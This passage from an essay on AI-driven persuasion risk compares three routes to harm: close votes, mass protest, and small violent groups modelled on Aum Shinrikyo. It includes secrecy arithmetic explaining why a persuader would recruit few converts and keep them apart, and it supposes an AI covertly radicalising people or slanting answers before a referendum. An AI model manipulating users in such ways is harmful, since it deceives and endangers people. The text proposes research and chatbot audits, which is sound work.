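Aum Shinrikyo attracted police attention and lost most of its members too late to prevent its attacks, which weakens the sceptical reply that dangerous groups usually attract attention or fall apart. Its members first murdered someone in early 1989, to stop him from leaving and exposing an earlier death, and the police did not raid its buildings until six years later. *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, published in The Strategist, notes that the police failed to connect the group to the Matsumoto attack. When the police finally came close, they prompted the attack on the subway. Between 80 and 90 percent of members left after the arrests, although one successor group was still gaining more than 100 new members a year a quarter of a century later.

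Attrition threatens a violent group more than a peaceful one, because one person who leaves can go to the police. To prevent this, Aum kidnapped or killed people who tried to get out. Larger groups are also more likely to be exposed. If each person who knows about a plot has a 1 percent chance per year of giving it away, independently of the others, ten people have about an 82 percent chance of keeping the secret for two years, while a hundred people have about a 13 percent chance. A persuader therefore has a reason to convert very few people and to keep them apart.

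An AI might suit that strategy because it can talk to each convert in private, without gathering them in a commune that could draw complaints from neighbours. But isolated converts can't easily share work that needs many people, and their conversations leave a written record on the company's servers unless they run the model themselves.

The people who took up spiral personas in 2025 were about as numerous as Aum's members in Japan, but they had no common plan. Nobody knows whether an AI could turn even 20 such people into a disciplined group that would kill on command.

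### What would settle which route matters most

The table compares the routes in a country of 100 million people, all of whom are assumed to vote.

| | Close vote | Mass protest | Violent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed | About 2 million for a 4-point margin | 3.5 million, as a rule of thumb | A few hundred or fewer |
| What each must do | Vote differently once | Turn out, perhaps repeatedly and at some risk | Give up everything, and be willing to kill |
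| Network limit | Hardly matters | Matters for winning over police and officials | Matters if members have to work together |
| Ceiling | Hardly matters | Matters unless the cause is already popular | Hardly matters |
| Attrition | Matters until polling day | Matters for as long as the campaign lasts | Matters most, since one defector can expose the rest |

The violent group needs by far the fewest people, but it isn't necessarily the most likely route to a catastrophe. Aum had a decade, a great deal of money and more than a thousand monastics, but it killed only dozens of people.

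To judge this route, researchers would need to know how often groups like Aum get as far as an attack. They would have to list small groups with violent doctrines as they form and follow them all, including the ones that quietly dissolve. The list would have to be long, because if one such group in 1,000 attempted mass murder, a study of 100 groups would have about a 90 percent chance of finding none that did.

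Evidence about votes would be easier to collect. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People quickly noticed, but they might not notice a slanted answer to a question about a referendum. To detect such a slant, outside auditors could ask every major chatbot the same political questions each day before a vote. Researchers could also survey a panel of users throughout the campaign. If one company's chatbot suddenly began to favour a side, they could check whether its users moved towards that side more than other people did.

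For protests, the most useful figure would be the number of people an AI can get to do something tiring or risky when nobody is paying them to listen. An AI that could fill a town square for a cause few people had supported a month earlier would not need an existing popular grievance to start a protest.
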